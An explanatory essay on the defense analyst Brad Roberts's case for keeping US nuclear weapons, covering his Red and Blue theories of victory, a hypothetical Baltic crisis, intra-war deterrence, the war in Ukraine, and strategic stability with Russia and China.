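# Brad Roberts on Nuclear Deterrence, Theories of Victory and Strategic Stability, from His 2016 Book to AI

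## The book and the debate it entered

Brad Roberts is an American defense analyst who helped write the Obama administration's nuclear policy. Since 2015 he has directed the Center for Global Security Research (CGSR), a think tank inside Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California. In his best-known work, *The Case for U.S. Nuclear Weapons in the 21st Century* (2015), he asks what purpose the US arsenal serves a generation after the Soviet Union fell, and whether the United States could safely rely on it less. He concludes that, for the time being, it could not. Much of the book concerns regional wars in which North Korea, Russia or China fights the United States, whose conventional forces are stronger, and tries to prevail by using nuclear weapons or threatening to. Roberts and his colleagues at CGSR have since applied these ideas to artificial intelligence and other new military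 technologies.

The book draws on Roberts's four years in the Pentagon, where he was deputy assistant secretary of defense for nuclear and missile defense policy from April 2009 to March 2013, according to *Brad Roberts*, a profile by the University of California's Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation (IGCC). In that post he was policy co-director of the Nuclear Posture Review, the study in which an administration sets out what its nuclear weapons are for and which ones it needs. He said in Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Roberts takes reins of Laboratory think tank* that he had also led NATO's review of its deterrence and defense posture and worked on comparable arrangements with Japan and South Korea. He wrote the book at Stanford University, where he was a consulting professor and William Perry Fellow from September 2013 to December 2014. He took over CGSR in late April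 2015 and was still its director in July 2026, according to the speaker list in IGCC's *Public Policy and Nuclear Threats Boot Camp* (2026).

Stanford University Press published the book in December 2015 with a 2016 copyright date, so citations of the same edition give different years. The Strategic Studies Quarterly review, which has the same title as the book, gives 2015, as does Roberts's later monograph on the subject, *On Theories of Victory, Red and Blue* (2020). Arms Control Wonk's review, *Nuclear Weapons in the 21st Century* (2016), gives 2016.

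### Deterrence and its vocabulary

Deterrence means persuading someone not to act by convincing them that they would lose more than they would gain. In *The Case for U.S. Nuclear Weapons in the 21st Century*, an interview with Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC), Roberts distinguishes between "using" nuclear weapons and "employing" them. He argues that the United States uses its nuclear weapons every day, because they make challengers hesitate and allies feel safer. To employ them is to fire them, which a president would consider only in extreme circumstances.

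It is hard to prove that deterrence works. If no attack comes, the threat may have prevented one, or nobody may have been planning one. The Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 can be cited both for and against it. Believers in deterrence point out that the United States and the Soviet Union stepped back from war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. But President Kennedy guessed that the chance of nuclear war was one in three, as the Harvard nuclear policy scholar Matthew Bunn (2026) notes in *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War*.

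Extended deterrence is a promise to defend allies, with nuclear weapons if necessary. When Roberts wrote, the United States gave security guarantees to more than forty allies in Europe, Northeast Asia and the Middle East, but only some of them had nuclear-backed guarantees. The Berlin crisis of 1961 illustrates the difficulty of such a promise. West Berlin lay deep inside East Germany, where Western troops could not have held out for long, so its safety depended on the fear that a fight there would spread. According to Bunn, Kennedy heard a briefing on an option for a nuclear first strike and directed an option that would "visibly increase the risk of nuclear war". He was putting American cities at risk to defend West Berlin, and both Moscow and the West Berliners had to believe he meant it.

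Convincing the West Berliners of this is an example of assurance, which means persuading allies or other states that they can rely on a promise of protection or restraint. Roberts borrows a rule from Denis Healey, a former British defense minister, who held that assuring allies is harder than deterring enemies. Healey estimated that it took roughly five percent credibility to deter the Russians and ninety-five percent to reassure the Europeans. The gap makes sense because a small chance of nuclear retaliation may be enough to stop an attacker, but it leaves an ally facing a much larger chance that no help will come. Roberts adds that enemies need assurance too, because "Stop or I'll shoot" won't deter someone who expects to be shot even after stopping.

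Limited nuclear war is a war in which one or both sides fire some nuclear weapons for a particular purpose and hold the rest back. In his CISAC interview, Roberts worries about a regional conflict that goes badly for a nuclear-armed aggressor, who then tries to "escalate his way out", betting that a few nuclear strikes would frighten the other side into stopping. He sets aside the classic Cold War fear of a massive surprise attack. Russia's war on Ukraine made limited nuclear use a more immediate concern. Bunn reports that in 2022, US agencies estimated a 50 percent chance that President Putin would use nuclear weapons if Ukraine's counteroffensive threatened Crimea. The estimate was never tested because Ukrainian forces did not come close to retaking the peninsula.

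Strategic stability is a condition in which nuclear rivals have no strong incentive to strike first or to race for advantage. Suppose two countries each keep all their missiles at a few known, exposed sites. Whoever fires first can destroy the other's force, so in a crisis even a leader who doesn't want war has a reason to fire early if he expects an attack. If both countries move the missiles onto submarines that nobody can find, they have much less reason to fire first, because the victim could still retaliate. Experts dispute what else stability requires. The Obama administration made strategic stability the organizing concept for nuclear relations with Russia and China, and Roberts devotes a good part of the book to why that proved so difficult.

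### Two camps and a commission

Roberts expected a new debate about nuclear weapons in Washington, partly because of the coming expense. For about twenty-five years the United States had paid only to operate and maintain its existing forces. Over the next twenty-five it would have to modernize or replace all its bombers, land-based missiles and submarines, and the weapons they carried. International conditions had also worsened. Russia had turned sharply against the West in 2014, North Korea was working on missiles that could reach the United States, and China was deploying a nuclear force able to survive an attack and strike back. Some allies wanted new evidence that the United States would keep its promises.

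In Roberts's view, the country was badly prepared for that argument because most participants had made up their minds long before. He sorts them into two camps. One wants to abolish nuclear weapons, fears nuclear terrorism as well as nuclear war, and thinks the United States has a particular duty to lead by reducing its own reliance on nuclear weapons. The other considers the weapons necessary and useful, doubts that abolition would make the world safer, and resists steps to marginalize them in US strategy. Roberts calls the first camp's case passionate and the second's pragmatic, and reports that each generally holds the other in contempt. By his account, they seldom debate each other and instead pursue separate agendas, and Congress deadlocks.

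Abolition had prominent supporters at the time. In January 2007 and January 2008, the former secretaries of state George Shultz and Henry Kissinger, the former defense secretary William Perry and the former senator Sam Nunn called in the *Wall Street Journal* for a world free of nuclear weapons. Baker Spring cites both articles in *Toward an Alternative Strategic Security Posture*. Some arguments for abolition are historical (the weapons are Cold War relics), some are moral (firing them would violate the laws of war), and others concern risk (nobody can prove that deterrence works, while the danger of the weapons is plain). Bunn makes a version of the risk argument by calculating that if the chance of nuclear war were one in a thousand each year for a century, the odds of at least one such war would be a little under 10 percent. Defenders of the arsenal can answer that disarming also carries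 a yearly risk, and that nobody has measured either risk.

In 2007, Congress created the Congressional Commission on the Strategic Posture of the United States, usually called the Strategic Posture Commission, with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans. In Roberts's paraphrase, Congress asked them whether there was a basis for enough bipartisanship to sustain nuclear policy over the long term and, if so, what it was. Perry, who had signed the abolition articles, was the chairman, and James Schlesinger, another former defense secretary, was his deputy. The Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA) helped with the classified and technical work, according to the United States Institute of Peace's *Congressional Commission on the Strategic Posture of the United States*. Roberts was on IDA's research staff until 2009, before he joined the government.

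The commission delivered its final report, *America's Strategic Posture*, in May 2009. Its members still disagreed on many matters, but they agreed on what Roberts calls the balanced approach, which combines political efforts to reduce nuclear dangers with military efforts to deter the ones that remain. They showed little enthusiasm for abolition, writing that the conditions for it "are not present today" and that creating them "would require a fundamental transformation of the world political order". Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Defending the Deterrent* quotes the passage with approval.

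People from both camps could sign this because it offers abolitionists movement toward disarmament and lets defenders of the arsenal keep a working deterrent in the meantime. But the formula does not specify how far diplomacy has to succeed before the United States can give up some of its weapons, or who has to move first, and the camps had originally split over those questions. It also depends on other governments. When the National Institute for Public Policy, a US think tank, reprinted the commission's summary in 2023, it remarked that the security environment had "deteriorated dramatically since 2009", so that the cooperative openings the commissioners had hoped for were hard to find.

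In a speech in Prague in April 2009, President Obama set out a vision of a world without nuclear weapons and committed himself to keeping deterrence effective for as long as such weapons existed. According to Roberts, the Obama administration embraced the balanced approach and used it to guide its nuclear policy. When the Nuclear Posture Review came out in April 2010, Perry and Schlesinger welcomed it in *Politico* as a sign of bipartisanship. But no third camp formed. Roberts writes that members of the other two camps sometimes praised the balanced approach but rarely backed any policy that departed from their own side's established positions.

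Roberts told CISAC that his main purpose in writing the book was to "reclaim the middle". The phrase describes his starting point, but the publisher presents the book as a reply to one side of the debate, the abolitionists, and the common belief that Washington could and should cut its arsenal further. Roberts's claim to the middle rests on his reasons for objecting to further cuts. He accepts them as a goal worth working toward, but objects because the administration he served tried in earnest to create the right conditions and mostly failed.

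### What Roberts set out to do

Roberts gives the book four objectives. The first two are to assess the Obama administration's attempt to create conditions in which the United States and other nuclear powers could make further cuts, and its parallel attempt to adapt deterrence to the problems of this century. The third is to judge whether the balanced approach still holds in a world that had changed in what he calls "significant and worrisome ways". The fourth is to repair what he considers a weak case for keeping nuclear weapons. Defenders of that case asserted that the weapons prevent major war between great powers. Roberts thought it an open question whether they would also prevent a limited war between such powers, and the general assertion did not help a government decide which weapons to buy.

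The book opens with a chapter on US policy since the Cold War, then covers adversaries before allies. Roberts starts with North Korea, as the clearest case of a regional challenger with nuclear arms, and introduces the idea of a theory of victory, a plausible set of principles for overcoming an enemy. He then sets out the American response. The next chapters cover Russia, China, extended deterrence in Europe, extended deterrence in Northeast Asia, and everyone else whom US nuclear policy has to assure, with one chapter for each. The last two chapters present the conclusions and their implications for future policy reviews.

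Roberts deliberately omits a program for strengthening the nonproliferation regime or preventing nuclear terrorism, a draft of a future arms control treaty with Russia, and advice on the nuclear competition in South Asia. He also does not list every condition that complete disarmament would require. He mentions but does not pursue one such condition, a system of international monitoring and enforcement that could deal with a state caught building bombs in secret. His argument that the time is not ripe for further reductions is therefore a claim about how other governments behaved in the years after 2009, and the book does not address whether abolition could ever be verified.

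Roberts writes that the views in the book are his own and that nobody should attribute them to the Obama administration, the Departments of Defense and Energy, Stanford or any other institution he has worked for. A reader still has reason to keep his old job in mind, because he is assessing policies he helped to make. He knows from the inside what the administration tried, and he has a stake in the judgment that it tried in good faith. He promises to mark where he is describing official policy and where he is going beyond it. One part he labels as his own is the third chapter's account of how the United States might prevail against a nuclear-armed opponent.

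## How a weaker nuclear power might expect to win, and the proposed answer

Roberts takes North Korea as his first case. He finds little solid evidence that it or any other potential adversary believes it could fight and win a major nuclear war against the United States. But North Korea wouldn't need to destroy American forces if it could persuade American leaders to stop fighting or not to start.

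Roberts takes two models of victory from classical strategists. Carl von Clausewitz, the nineteenth-century Prussian general, held that war serves political ends. In his model, a side wins when its enemy reaches a culminating point and prefers the terms on offer to the losses and risks of fighting on. North Korea would win this way if it fired a nuclear weapon at a base in the region and Washington then accepted a ceasefire on North Korea's terms. For Sun Tzu, the ancient Chinese writer, the best victory comes without any fighting. North Korea would achieve this if South Korea backed down in a dispute because it feared a nuclear strike.

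Roberts arranges these possibilities along a spectrum of deterrence challenges, from the lowest level of conflict to the highest. The spectrum helps him find the points at which a leader decides whether to escalate and Washington would want to influence that decision. The same threat can work differently at different points. A threat to overthrow the regime may discourage an invasion, but a ruler who already expects to be overthrown has little left to lose by firing a nuclear weapon.

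Roberts warns that the evidence for what North Korea's leaders think is piecemeal, incomplete and of varying credibility. Leaders who fear an American attack have good reason to sound ready for nuclear war, so their statements may mix real doctrine with propaganda and wishful thinking. He urges analysts not to combine the fragments into a military logic that those leaders might reject. Even so, he concludes that North Korea has a small number of nuclear-backed theories of victory, and that the United States would be unwise to wait for proof.

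A strategy matches a government's goals with the actions it will take and the tools it will use, while a theory of victory explains why those actions should achieve the goals. Suppose a country blockades an enemy's ports to make it withdraw from occupied land. The aim, the blockade and the ships make up the strategy. The theory of victory is the claim that the enemy's leaders will withdraw when they run short of oil, rather than seize an oilfield elsewhere. Roberts complains that planners often leave such claims unstated, so nobody can test them.

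### The Red theory

In his 2020 paper, *On Theories of Victory, Red and Blue*, Roberts extends the account to Russia and China. He uses the wargamers' labels Red for Russia, China or North Korea, and Blue for the United States and its allies. He knows of no official Russian or Chinese document that sets out a complete theory, so he reconstructs one from military journals, teaching materials, policy papers and years of talks with experts from both countries. By his account, both militaries studied how the United States fought in Kuwait and Kosovo, and could see that its superior forces take time to arrive because they have to cross oceans and depend on allies' ports and airfields.

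The resulting theory has four steps. Red moves to the next step only if the previous one has failed to end the war on Red's terms.

1. Red quickly seizes territory and presents a fait accompli, a gain meant to look too costly for others to reverse.
2. If the United States prepares to reverse it, Red tries to split the allies from one another and from Washington, which would then have to fight alone or not at all.
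3. If the coalition holds, Red attacks allied territory and the US forces in the region or on their way to it. In extreme circumstances it might fire shorter-range nuclear weapons.
4. If Red's army or regime is in danger, Red makes a limited strike on the US homeland, nuclear or otherwise, to show that worse could follow.

Red's idea of winning becomes less ambitious as the conflict goes on. At first it means keeping the land and showing every American ally that the US guarantee is worthless. By the end it means surviving with the ability to fight again.

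Red's confidence depends on three supposed asymmetries. The most important is in stakes: a war on Russia's or China's border would threaten the state and its rulers, while the United States would be fighting mainly for its reputation. Geography also favors Red, which can hit US forces and allies from its own territory. If the United States strikes that territory in return, it may think it is responding in kind, but Red will see an escalation. Finally, Russian and Chinese experts tend to think that authoritarian governments decide faster and can ignore public opposition, and that democracies lose their nerve.

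Russia and China differ most over nuclear weapons. Russia has built them into its plans for regional war, while China has kept them in the background, promised not to use them first, and relied on conventional missiles, cyberattacks and anti-satellite weapons. Chinese writing on "war control" also leaves room for compromise, which Roberts finds alarmingly rare in Russian writing. *Winning Conventional Regional Wars Against Nuclear-Armed Adversaries* (Cortino, Durkalec and colleagues, 2019), a summary of a CGSR workshop, ranks four possible Chinese theories of victory by Beijing's likely preference. China would most like to win without fighting. Failing that, it would try to keep the United States out of the war, then to limit the American intervention, and at worst to salvage what it could without crossing the nuclear threshold.

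Below the level of armed conflict, in what strategists call the gray zone, Red tries to keep Blue from ever facing the kind of hard choices that Red forces on it in a war. For example, China can build a base on an unoccupied reef in a series of steps, none of which seems worth a fight.

Roberts considers parts of the Red theory wishful. It depends on Western publics being unwilling to make sacrifices, and on violence making them more cautious when it might make them furious. He compares this with the miscalculations of Japan's leaders before Pearl Harbor and of Saddam Hussein when he annexed Kuwait. Both miscalculations still led to wars, so the weaknesses in Red's theory give Blue only some reassurance.

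### The Blue answer

In 2015, Roberts thought the United States had only pieces of an answer. Three years later, the National Defense Strategy Commission, a bipartisan panel, warned that the country could lose a war against Russia or China and criticized the Pentagon's thinking about escalation. Roberts offers his Blue theory as a set of hypotheses to develop and test.

Roberts thinks Blue cannot control escalation against a major nuclear power by keeping a war at a level where American forces have the upper hand, because such a power can nearly always respond in some way that hurts. He proposes that Blue instead influence Red's escalation calculus, meaning how its leaders weigh the likely gains, losses and risks of the next step up. Missile defenses reduce what Red can expect to gain from a few missile strikes. Better strike forces increase what it stands to lose, and drawing more countries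 into the response makes the risk harder to calculate. Blue wins if Red's leaders lose confidence in their next step and settle. For Roberts, victory means preserving the sovereignty and safety of the United States and its allies, the regional order, and America's standing as a guarantor, and does not require conquest.

He also answers the three asymmetries, with uneven success. He argues that America's stake would be large, because failing to defend one ally would undermine its promises to all the others. That is plausible, but it can restrain Red's leaders only if they believe it. He also argues that rulers who hold power by force have reason to fear their own people in a damaging war, and notes that analysts have written little about this weakness. On geography, he says only that the United States would respond strongly to any significant attack, which does not remove Red's advantage of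 fighting close to home.

### A seizure of Baltic territory

Roberts writes about NATO's northern flank as a whole, but the moves and countermoves he describes are easier to follow in a single location. Suppose Russia considers seizing a strip of Estonia, Latvia or Lithuania, the three Baltic states in NATO.

Russia first has to decide whether to attack. Under the Red theory, it would strike before American reinforcements could cross the Atlantic, then frighten Western publics with the consequences of taking the land back. NATO has to have its counter in place before an attack. After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, the alliance strengthened its northern flank, where its multinational force includes American, British and French troops. Russia would have to kill soldiers from many countries, including three nuclear powers, and could get stuck in a long war.

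If Russia attacks anyway and takes the land, NATO's governments have to decide whether to fight for it. Russia would tailor its threats to different countries and use what its theorists call reflexive control, which means feeding opponents information that makes them more cautious. Blue would move troops and missile defenses to the exposed allies to give them less reason to drop out, and send rapid-reaction forces to begin pushing the Russians back.

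As reinforcements head for Europe, Russia has to choose between giving up its gain and inflicting more damage on NATO. Russian military writers describe a "prescribed dosage" of damage, enough to make NATO stop but not enough to make it escalate. Russia might begin by firing conventional missiles at ports and airfields and attacking satellites and computer networks. NATO would disperse its forces, protect the ports and strike military targets inside Russia that supported the invasion. Those strikes might bring Russia closer to using nuclear weapons, because Moscow could see them as a threat to the state. If Russia did fire one or a few nuclear weapons in Europe, Roberts's theory calls for NATO to reply proportionately while visibly preparing more forces.

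If its invading army faced destruction, Russia might make a limited strike on the United States itself. Blue would try to prevent this by defending the Washington area against cruise missiles and threatening to retaliate. It would also try to convince Moscow that an attack on American soil would give Americans a much larger stake in the war. Roberts wants Russia's leaders to have an alternative then that protects some of their interests even though they lose the land.

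A war would probably spread. Cortino and colleagues report that Russian planners think of a regional war as a war against a coalition, with a front from Norway to Turkey. American forces sent to Europe would be unavailable in Asia, where China might take advantage of their absence. Roberts sees only two remedies for this, relying more on nuclear weapons or depending more on allies with stronger forces of their own, and Washington has avoided both.

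### Objections to "victory"

Roberts wrote in *On the Need for a Blue Theory of Victory* (War on the Rocks) that he kept meeting American skeptics of his approach but few allied ones. Some skeptics trusted that no enemy would dare cross a major American red line. Others disliked the word "victory", especially for nuclear conflict.

The critics' bluntest complaint is that the word "victory" is meaningless because nobody wins a war, least of all a nuclear one. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, Kennedy warned that the fruits of victory in a worldwide nuclear war would be ashes. Roberts agrees that nobody could win an all-out nuclear war. But he argues that Red seems to think it can win a limited war by threatening to escalate, and that Blue has to defeat that belief. He rejects the milder term "theory of success" because he thinks Moscow and Beijing have framed the conflict as one in which their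 gain is America's loss.

Other critics accept that wars have winners but think that aiming for victory is a poor way to make peace. A government determined to win may fight harder than is safe against a nuclear-armed enemy, and the settlement it imposes may lead to another war, as happened after the First World War. Roberts responds by requiring the theory to explain how Blue's way of fighting and ending the war would produce a lasting peace.

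The practical objection is harder to answer. Political leaders seldom define victory clearly, allies want different things, and the enemy upsets every plan. In the Korean War, South Korea's leaders wanted to reunify the peninsula, while the United States aimed to restore the prewar division. Hints of a larger American aim led European governments to talk of withdrawing their support. Roberts responds with more requirements, including clear political guidance and attention to allies' interests. These would improve a plan, but he doesn't show that a coalition could meet them during a war.

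### After the first nuclear strike

The most doubtful part of the Blue theory is what happens once Red has fired a nuclear weapon. Roberts hypothesizes that a proportionate nuclear reply would show Red that it had misjudged Blue's resolve. Red would then hold back, knowing that another strike would give Blue still more reason to fight.

The proportionate reply is close to the bet Roberts criticizes Red for making, that limited violence will sober an enemy without enraging it. He writes that this bet looks especially unpromising when both sides have roughly equal stakes, yet he also argues that Blue's stake would be no smaller than Red's. If he is right about the stakes, his own reasoning counts against the proportionate reply. He acknowledges that Red might have expected such a reply and decided in advance to absorb it, or might react with rage. Cortino and colleagues list the hypothesis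 behind this reply among Blue ideas that may rest on false assumptions.

Fiona Cunningham and Taylor Fravel argued in *Dangerous Confidence?* (2019) that Chinese strategists doubt anyone could control a nuclear war. They pointed to China's plans for retaliation, its lack of tactical nuclear weapons and its failure to plan for limited nuclear use, according to *Toward Improved Theories of Victory in Conflicts with Nuclear-Armed Adversaries* (Potter, Buchanan and Wesson, 2026), a bibliography for a CGSR workshop. This doubt makes a Chinese first strike less likely, but it also makes a limited American strike more dangerous, because Chinese leaders who don't believe in limited nuclear war may not recognize that a strike is limited. Cunningham and Fravel warned that Chinese pessimism and American optimism could together create pressure for rapid escalation to unlimited nuclear war. China has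 since expanded its nuclear forces, so their 2019 evidence may no longer describe its options.

Wargames offer some evidence about when people would fire nuclear weapons. In *Evidence of the Unthinkable* (2023), Andrew Reddie and Bethany Goldblum used an online game called SIGNAL and survey experiments to study whether having tailored nuclear weapons makes players more likely to use them. Potter and colleagues report that the study found limited support for that idea. Players distinguished between types of weapon and used lower-yield ones in place of higher-yield ones when they had the choice. Players may therefore see a small nuclear reply as a real alternative to a large one, but this doesn't show whether the enemy would stop after receiving it.

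The Heritage Foundation (2026), a conservative think tank, reports more encouraging results from a simulated war with China. With American nonstrategic nuclear weapons in the region, China used nuclear weapons first in about 10 percent of cases, compared with 15 percent in the baseline. The American side won 35 percent of the cases with those weapons, and another 31 percent ended in negotiation. According to the report, the weapons led Beijing to expect greater losses from escalating. But the results depend on what the simulation's designers assumed about how Chinese leaders weigh such losses, which is the point in dispute.

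Even if the shooting stopped, Blue would have to decide whether to punish Red for using a nuclear weapon. Only restoring the old borders might teach other governments that a nuclear strike carries little penalty. During the Korean War, many Americans argued on similar grounds that repelling the North was not enough. But the strategist Fred Iklé warned that the greater an enemy's losses in a war, the more firmly it holds to its own terms for peace. Roberts calls punishment a central, unresolved question and says that nobody should wish the dilemma away. He then suggests that Blue won't have to face it, because America's strategic forces make any nuclear escalation too risky for Red. That argument cannot resolve the dilemma in the case he is considering, where Red has already used a nuclear weapon.

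### The turn to intra-war deterrence

In 2020, Roberts rejected deterrence as the core of the Blue theory because people associated it with nuclear strategy and the Cold War, and because it offered little new thinking about how to win. But he made it central in *Between Tragedy and Catastrophe* (2025), a paper on intra-war deterrence, which means persuading an enemy to hold back, de-escalate or stop after war has begun. According to Potter and colleagues, Roberts argues that this idea should guide American and allied preparations, rather than "escalation control" or "escalation management".

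The approach is much the same, since Blue still tries to change how Red's leaders judge costs and risks. The new term makes the aim more modest. It also separates three decisions that may need different kinds of pressure. For example, a leader willing to forgo a nuclear strike may still refuse to end the war.

Roberts also reports that wargames have produced little consensus among experts on how to make intra-war deterrence work against China, Russia or North Korea. Contributors to CSIS's *Project Atom 2025* (2025), a set of proposed strategies for managing escalation with China, also disagreed about how useful nuclear weapons would be for deterrence. In 2024, Jacob Heim and two colleagues at RAND compared five American theories of victory for a limited war over Taiwan. According to Potter and colleagues, Heim's team favored denial, which means destroying the ships and aircraft that an invasion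 needs. The team thought that making the war too damaging for China to continue could also work, but judged nuclear brinkmanship unsound. These conclusions support the part of Roberts's theory that would defeat the fait accompli by conventional means, but give less support to contests of nerve later in the war.

In February 2026, the Center for Global Security Research (CGSR) held a workshop built around a wargame that teams could play repeatedly to accumulate results. In a summary with the same title as the bibliography, CGSR (2026) concluded that Blue still needed a map of the courses of action open to each side at the main decision points. Roberts had asked for this kind of systematic testing six years earlier.

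### Ukraine as a test

Russia's war on Ukraine is the closest thing to a real test of the Red theory, but it is an imperfect one. Ukraine does not belong to NATO, so no American promise to defend it was at stake, and US forces have not fought Russia there. The war therefore does not test whether the allies would stay united if Russia attacked one of them.

Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014 fits the idea of a fait accompli well, because Russia took the territory quickly and no outside power went to war to reverse it. The full invasion of February 2022 instead led to a long war, which an attacker following the Red theory would try to avoid. Chyba (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence After Ukraine Review*, calls the invasion a failure of deterrence by the United States, NATO and Ukraine, but notes that Ukraine remained unconquered and nuclear weapons unused. Lissner and Warden, two former Biden administration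 officials, write that Russia performed worse than expected but rebuilt its forces and sustained its economy.

Russia's nuclear threats did not stop Western governments from arming Ukraine, but the threats, and the fear of what Russia might do next, seem to have limited the help. *Averting acute escalation in Russia’s war against Ukraine* (2025), an article in *International Affairs*, attributes key Western restraints partly to the new dangers of responding to Russia's extreme actions and rhetoric. It argues that US policy was overcautious from early 2023 onward, with serious consequences for Ukraine. A Russian planner could conclude that the threats worked well enough to use again, but a Western planner could reply that Russia did not fire a nuclear weapon, even though it gave up none of its war aims and NATO countries were supplying Ukraine.

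The war in Ukraine may also change how Russia would fight its next war. Kristin Ven Bruusgaard, a Norwegian scholar of Russian strategy, found that Russia stressed early nuclear use when its conventional forces were weak in the early 2000s, and relied on it less as those forces improved. If that pattern holds, Russia's reliance on early nuclear use in a Baltic war would depend partly on how fully it had replaced its losses in Ukraine.

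## Strategic stability with Russia and China, and the case for keeping the arsenal

The Red and Blue theories deal with a confrontation that has already begun. The Obama administration also wanted to make any confrontation with Russia or China less likely to turn nuclear, and to prepare the way for further cuts in nuclear weapons. It pursued both aims under the heading of strategic stability but made little progress. Largely because of that experience, Roberts concludes that the United States should keep its arsenal for now.

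### What stability requires

Strategic stability has two parts. Crisis stability means that neither side in a confrontation has a strong incentive to strike first. Arms race stability means that neither has a strong incentive in peacetime to build more weapons or new types. Improving one can weaken the other. For example, China can make a crisis safer by putting more missiles on submarines and trucks, but American planners may respond to the larger Chinese force by enlarging their own.

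Other definitions are narrower. In *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Trinkunas and Lin (2026) define stability as a condition in which rivals deter each other and have no rational incentive to escalate to nuclear use during a conflict. Their definition includes deterrence but leaves out arms racing. Two countries that kept adding well-protected missiles at the same pace could be stable by this definition, but they would fail the arms race half of the two-part definition.

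Two countries can deter each other in normal times and still have an unstable relationship, if each knows that whichever fired first in a crisis would suffer far less. Stability does not guarantee peace either. Rivals who trust that neither will use nuclear weapons may feel freer to hurt each other in other ways, which theorists call the stability-instability paradox. Trinkunas and Lin suggest that the war in Ukraine may be an example, since Russia attacked and the West sent Ukraine advanced weapons while both sides feared nuclear escalation.

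Roberts regards the requirements of stability as unsettled, and later scholarship on China and Russia supports this view. *Back from the Brink* (Peczeli, Hoffman and colleagues, 2026), an annotated bibliography for a CGSR workshop, summarizes the Chinese scholar Li Bin's account of two schools among Chinese experts. One school uses roughly the two-part definition. The other means a comprehensive stability among nations that depends on many factors, so talks about it could reasonably include American arms sales to Taiwan. Nicolò Fasola and Derek Averre found that key official Russian documents put deterrence at the core of defense policy and give arms control less and less weight. Washington, Moscow and Beijing could therefore all endorse "strategic stability" and still disagree about what to negotiate.

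### Two disappointments

According to Roberts, the administration adopted strategic stability as a counterpoint to an emphasis on deterrence. Instead of mainly warning Moscow and Beijing what it might do to them, the United States could offer them confidence that their own forces could survive an attack and retaliate, which they may also want. Stability also suited the balanced approach, because well-chosen limits could shrink arsenals without making either side more nervous.

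With Russia, the administration could point to New START, a 2010 treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons. In *The Future of Nuclear Weapons*, a review of Roberts's book, the former Pentagon official Jan Lodal (2016) wrote that the treaty froze the numbers without reducing them much and left tactical and reserve weapons uncontrolled. Russia then annexed Crimea, and Roberts calls the spring of 2014 a sharp turning point, because leaders in both capitals had spent more than two decades trying to improve relations. He also thought the West had been slow to notice that Russian military planning still centered on a possible war with the West.

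Andreas Lutsch of the University of Würzburg describes other worries Roberts had about Russia in a review of his work. Moscow and Washington had both plainly wanted to avoid nuclear war during the Berlin and Cuban crises, but Roberts thought Russia's interest in avoiding first use was no longer as clear. He also considered the imbalance between Russia and NATO in shorter-range nuclear weapons an urgent problem, though he did not want NATO to match Russia weapon for weapon.

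Roberts and Lodal disagree about why Russia turned against the West. By Lodal's account, Roberts believes that Russian leaders really felt threatened by NATO's expansion, by American missile defenses meant to counter Iran, and by the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq. Lodal thinks Putin largely concocted the threat to win support at home. Limits on missile defense might ease a real fear, but a ruler who needs a foreign enemy has reason to refuse reassurance. Lodal relies on Steven Lee Myers's biography of Putin, which is better evidence about Putin's motives than about what Russia's military planners believe. Both accounts could be partly right, since Putin could be exploiting a fear that his generals really hold.

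Relations with China had not ruptured in this way when Roberts wrote, and he asks in his chapter whether they might. The administration had trouble advancing its stability agenda with China too. A later account by the Chinese scholar Wu Riqiang, summarized by Peczeli and colleagues, helps explain why. Wu says China puts building up its capabilities ahead of reassuring others, keeps a high level of secrecy, and sees arms control as a way for others to restrain it. Secrecy helps protect a small force because an attacker has to find missiles to destroy them, but it also leads American planners to prepare for the worst.

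Chinese experts, for their part, complain that Washington wants to discuss stability while abandoning it in practice. Fiona Cunningham found that the American pursuit of weapons able to destroy nuclear forces had long driven China's nuclear modernization. The historian Francis Gavin, whom Trinkunas and Lin cite, goes further, arguing that the United States has never truly accepted that an enemy's nuclear weapons should deter it. If he is right, the Chinese complaint has some merit, because stability requires each side to accept the other's ability to retaliate.

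### Allies, and restraint among three powers

The United States could not settle these matters with Moscow and Beijing alone, because its allies also depend on its nuclear weapons. It stations nuclear bombs in Europe that some allies' aircraft would carry in a war. Japan and South Korea rely on American nuclear forces based elsewhere, and Roberts did not recommend returning tactical nuclear weapons to South Korea. To help assure both countries, the Obama administration set up regular talks on extended deterrence in 2010. It also relied on regional missile defenses and aircraft that could bring nuclear weapons to the region.

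Roberts uses the name "Healey theorem" for Denis Healey's rule that assuring allies is harder than deterring enemies. In Roberts's version, allies want confidence that they will escape coercion, aggression and the harms of war. A threat to retaliate against Russia after it has destroyed Warsaw may deter Russia, but it offers the Poles limited comfort. An arsenal large enough to deter an attack may therefore be too small to reassure allies. Brooks (2013), in *Extended Deterrence, Assurance, and Reassurance in the Pacific*, considered the problem most pronounced in Northeast Asia. An ally that loses confidence might build its own bomb, and according to Lutsch, discussing this possibility was no longer taboo within US alliances.

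Measures that assure an ally can also damage stability. American missile defenses in Japan, for example, may make the Japanese feel safer from North Korea. But if Chinese leaders fear that the same defenses could help stop China's retaliatory missiles, they may build more missiles, and Japan may then ask for more protection.

Russia, China and the United States also each need assurance that the others won't exploit their restraint. This is harder with three powers than with two, because three countries can't each match the combined forces of the other two. If each has 1,000 warheads, each faces 2,000. If the United States then builds up to 2,000 to match both rivals, Russia and China each face 3,000. Under an agreement, at least one of the three would have to accept a smaller force than the other two have together, and trust them not to combine against it.

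Roberts applies the idea of assurance to Americans as well. He argues that having nuclear weapons helps convince the United States that it can bear the risks of leading its alliances.

### The argument for waiting

Roberts concludes that the time is not ripe for substantial changes in the number or role of American nuclear weapons. He reasons that other nuclear-armed states are not prepared to join the United States in further substantial cuts, and that unilateral cuts would harm the United States and its allies.

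The argument also assumes that the United States will keep its alliances. According to Lutsch, Roberts considers the alternatives dangerous, including isolationism and letting allies acquire nuclear weapons. If the United States gave up its alliances, it would still have to deter attacks on its own territory, but it would lose much of Roberts's reason for keeping a larger arsenal than that requires.

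Roberts writes that changes over the next twenty-five or fifty years could substantially reduce the need for nuclear weapons, but that nobody can assume such changes now. Todd Moenster, an Air Force officer who reviewed Roberts favorably, quotes his remark that "for now, we must cope with the reality we face". Lodal nonetheless describes the book as a case for keeping a robust force "indefinitely" and thinks Roberts wants to give up the goal of disarmament. Most other reviewers think he keeps abolition as a distant goal. Roberts names no date and no measurable test for when conditions would allow cuts, so a government could agree with him and postpone them for decades.

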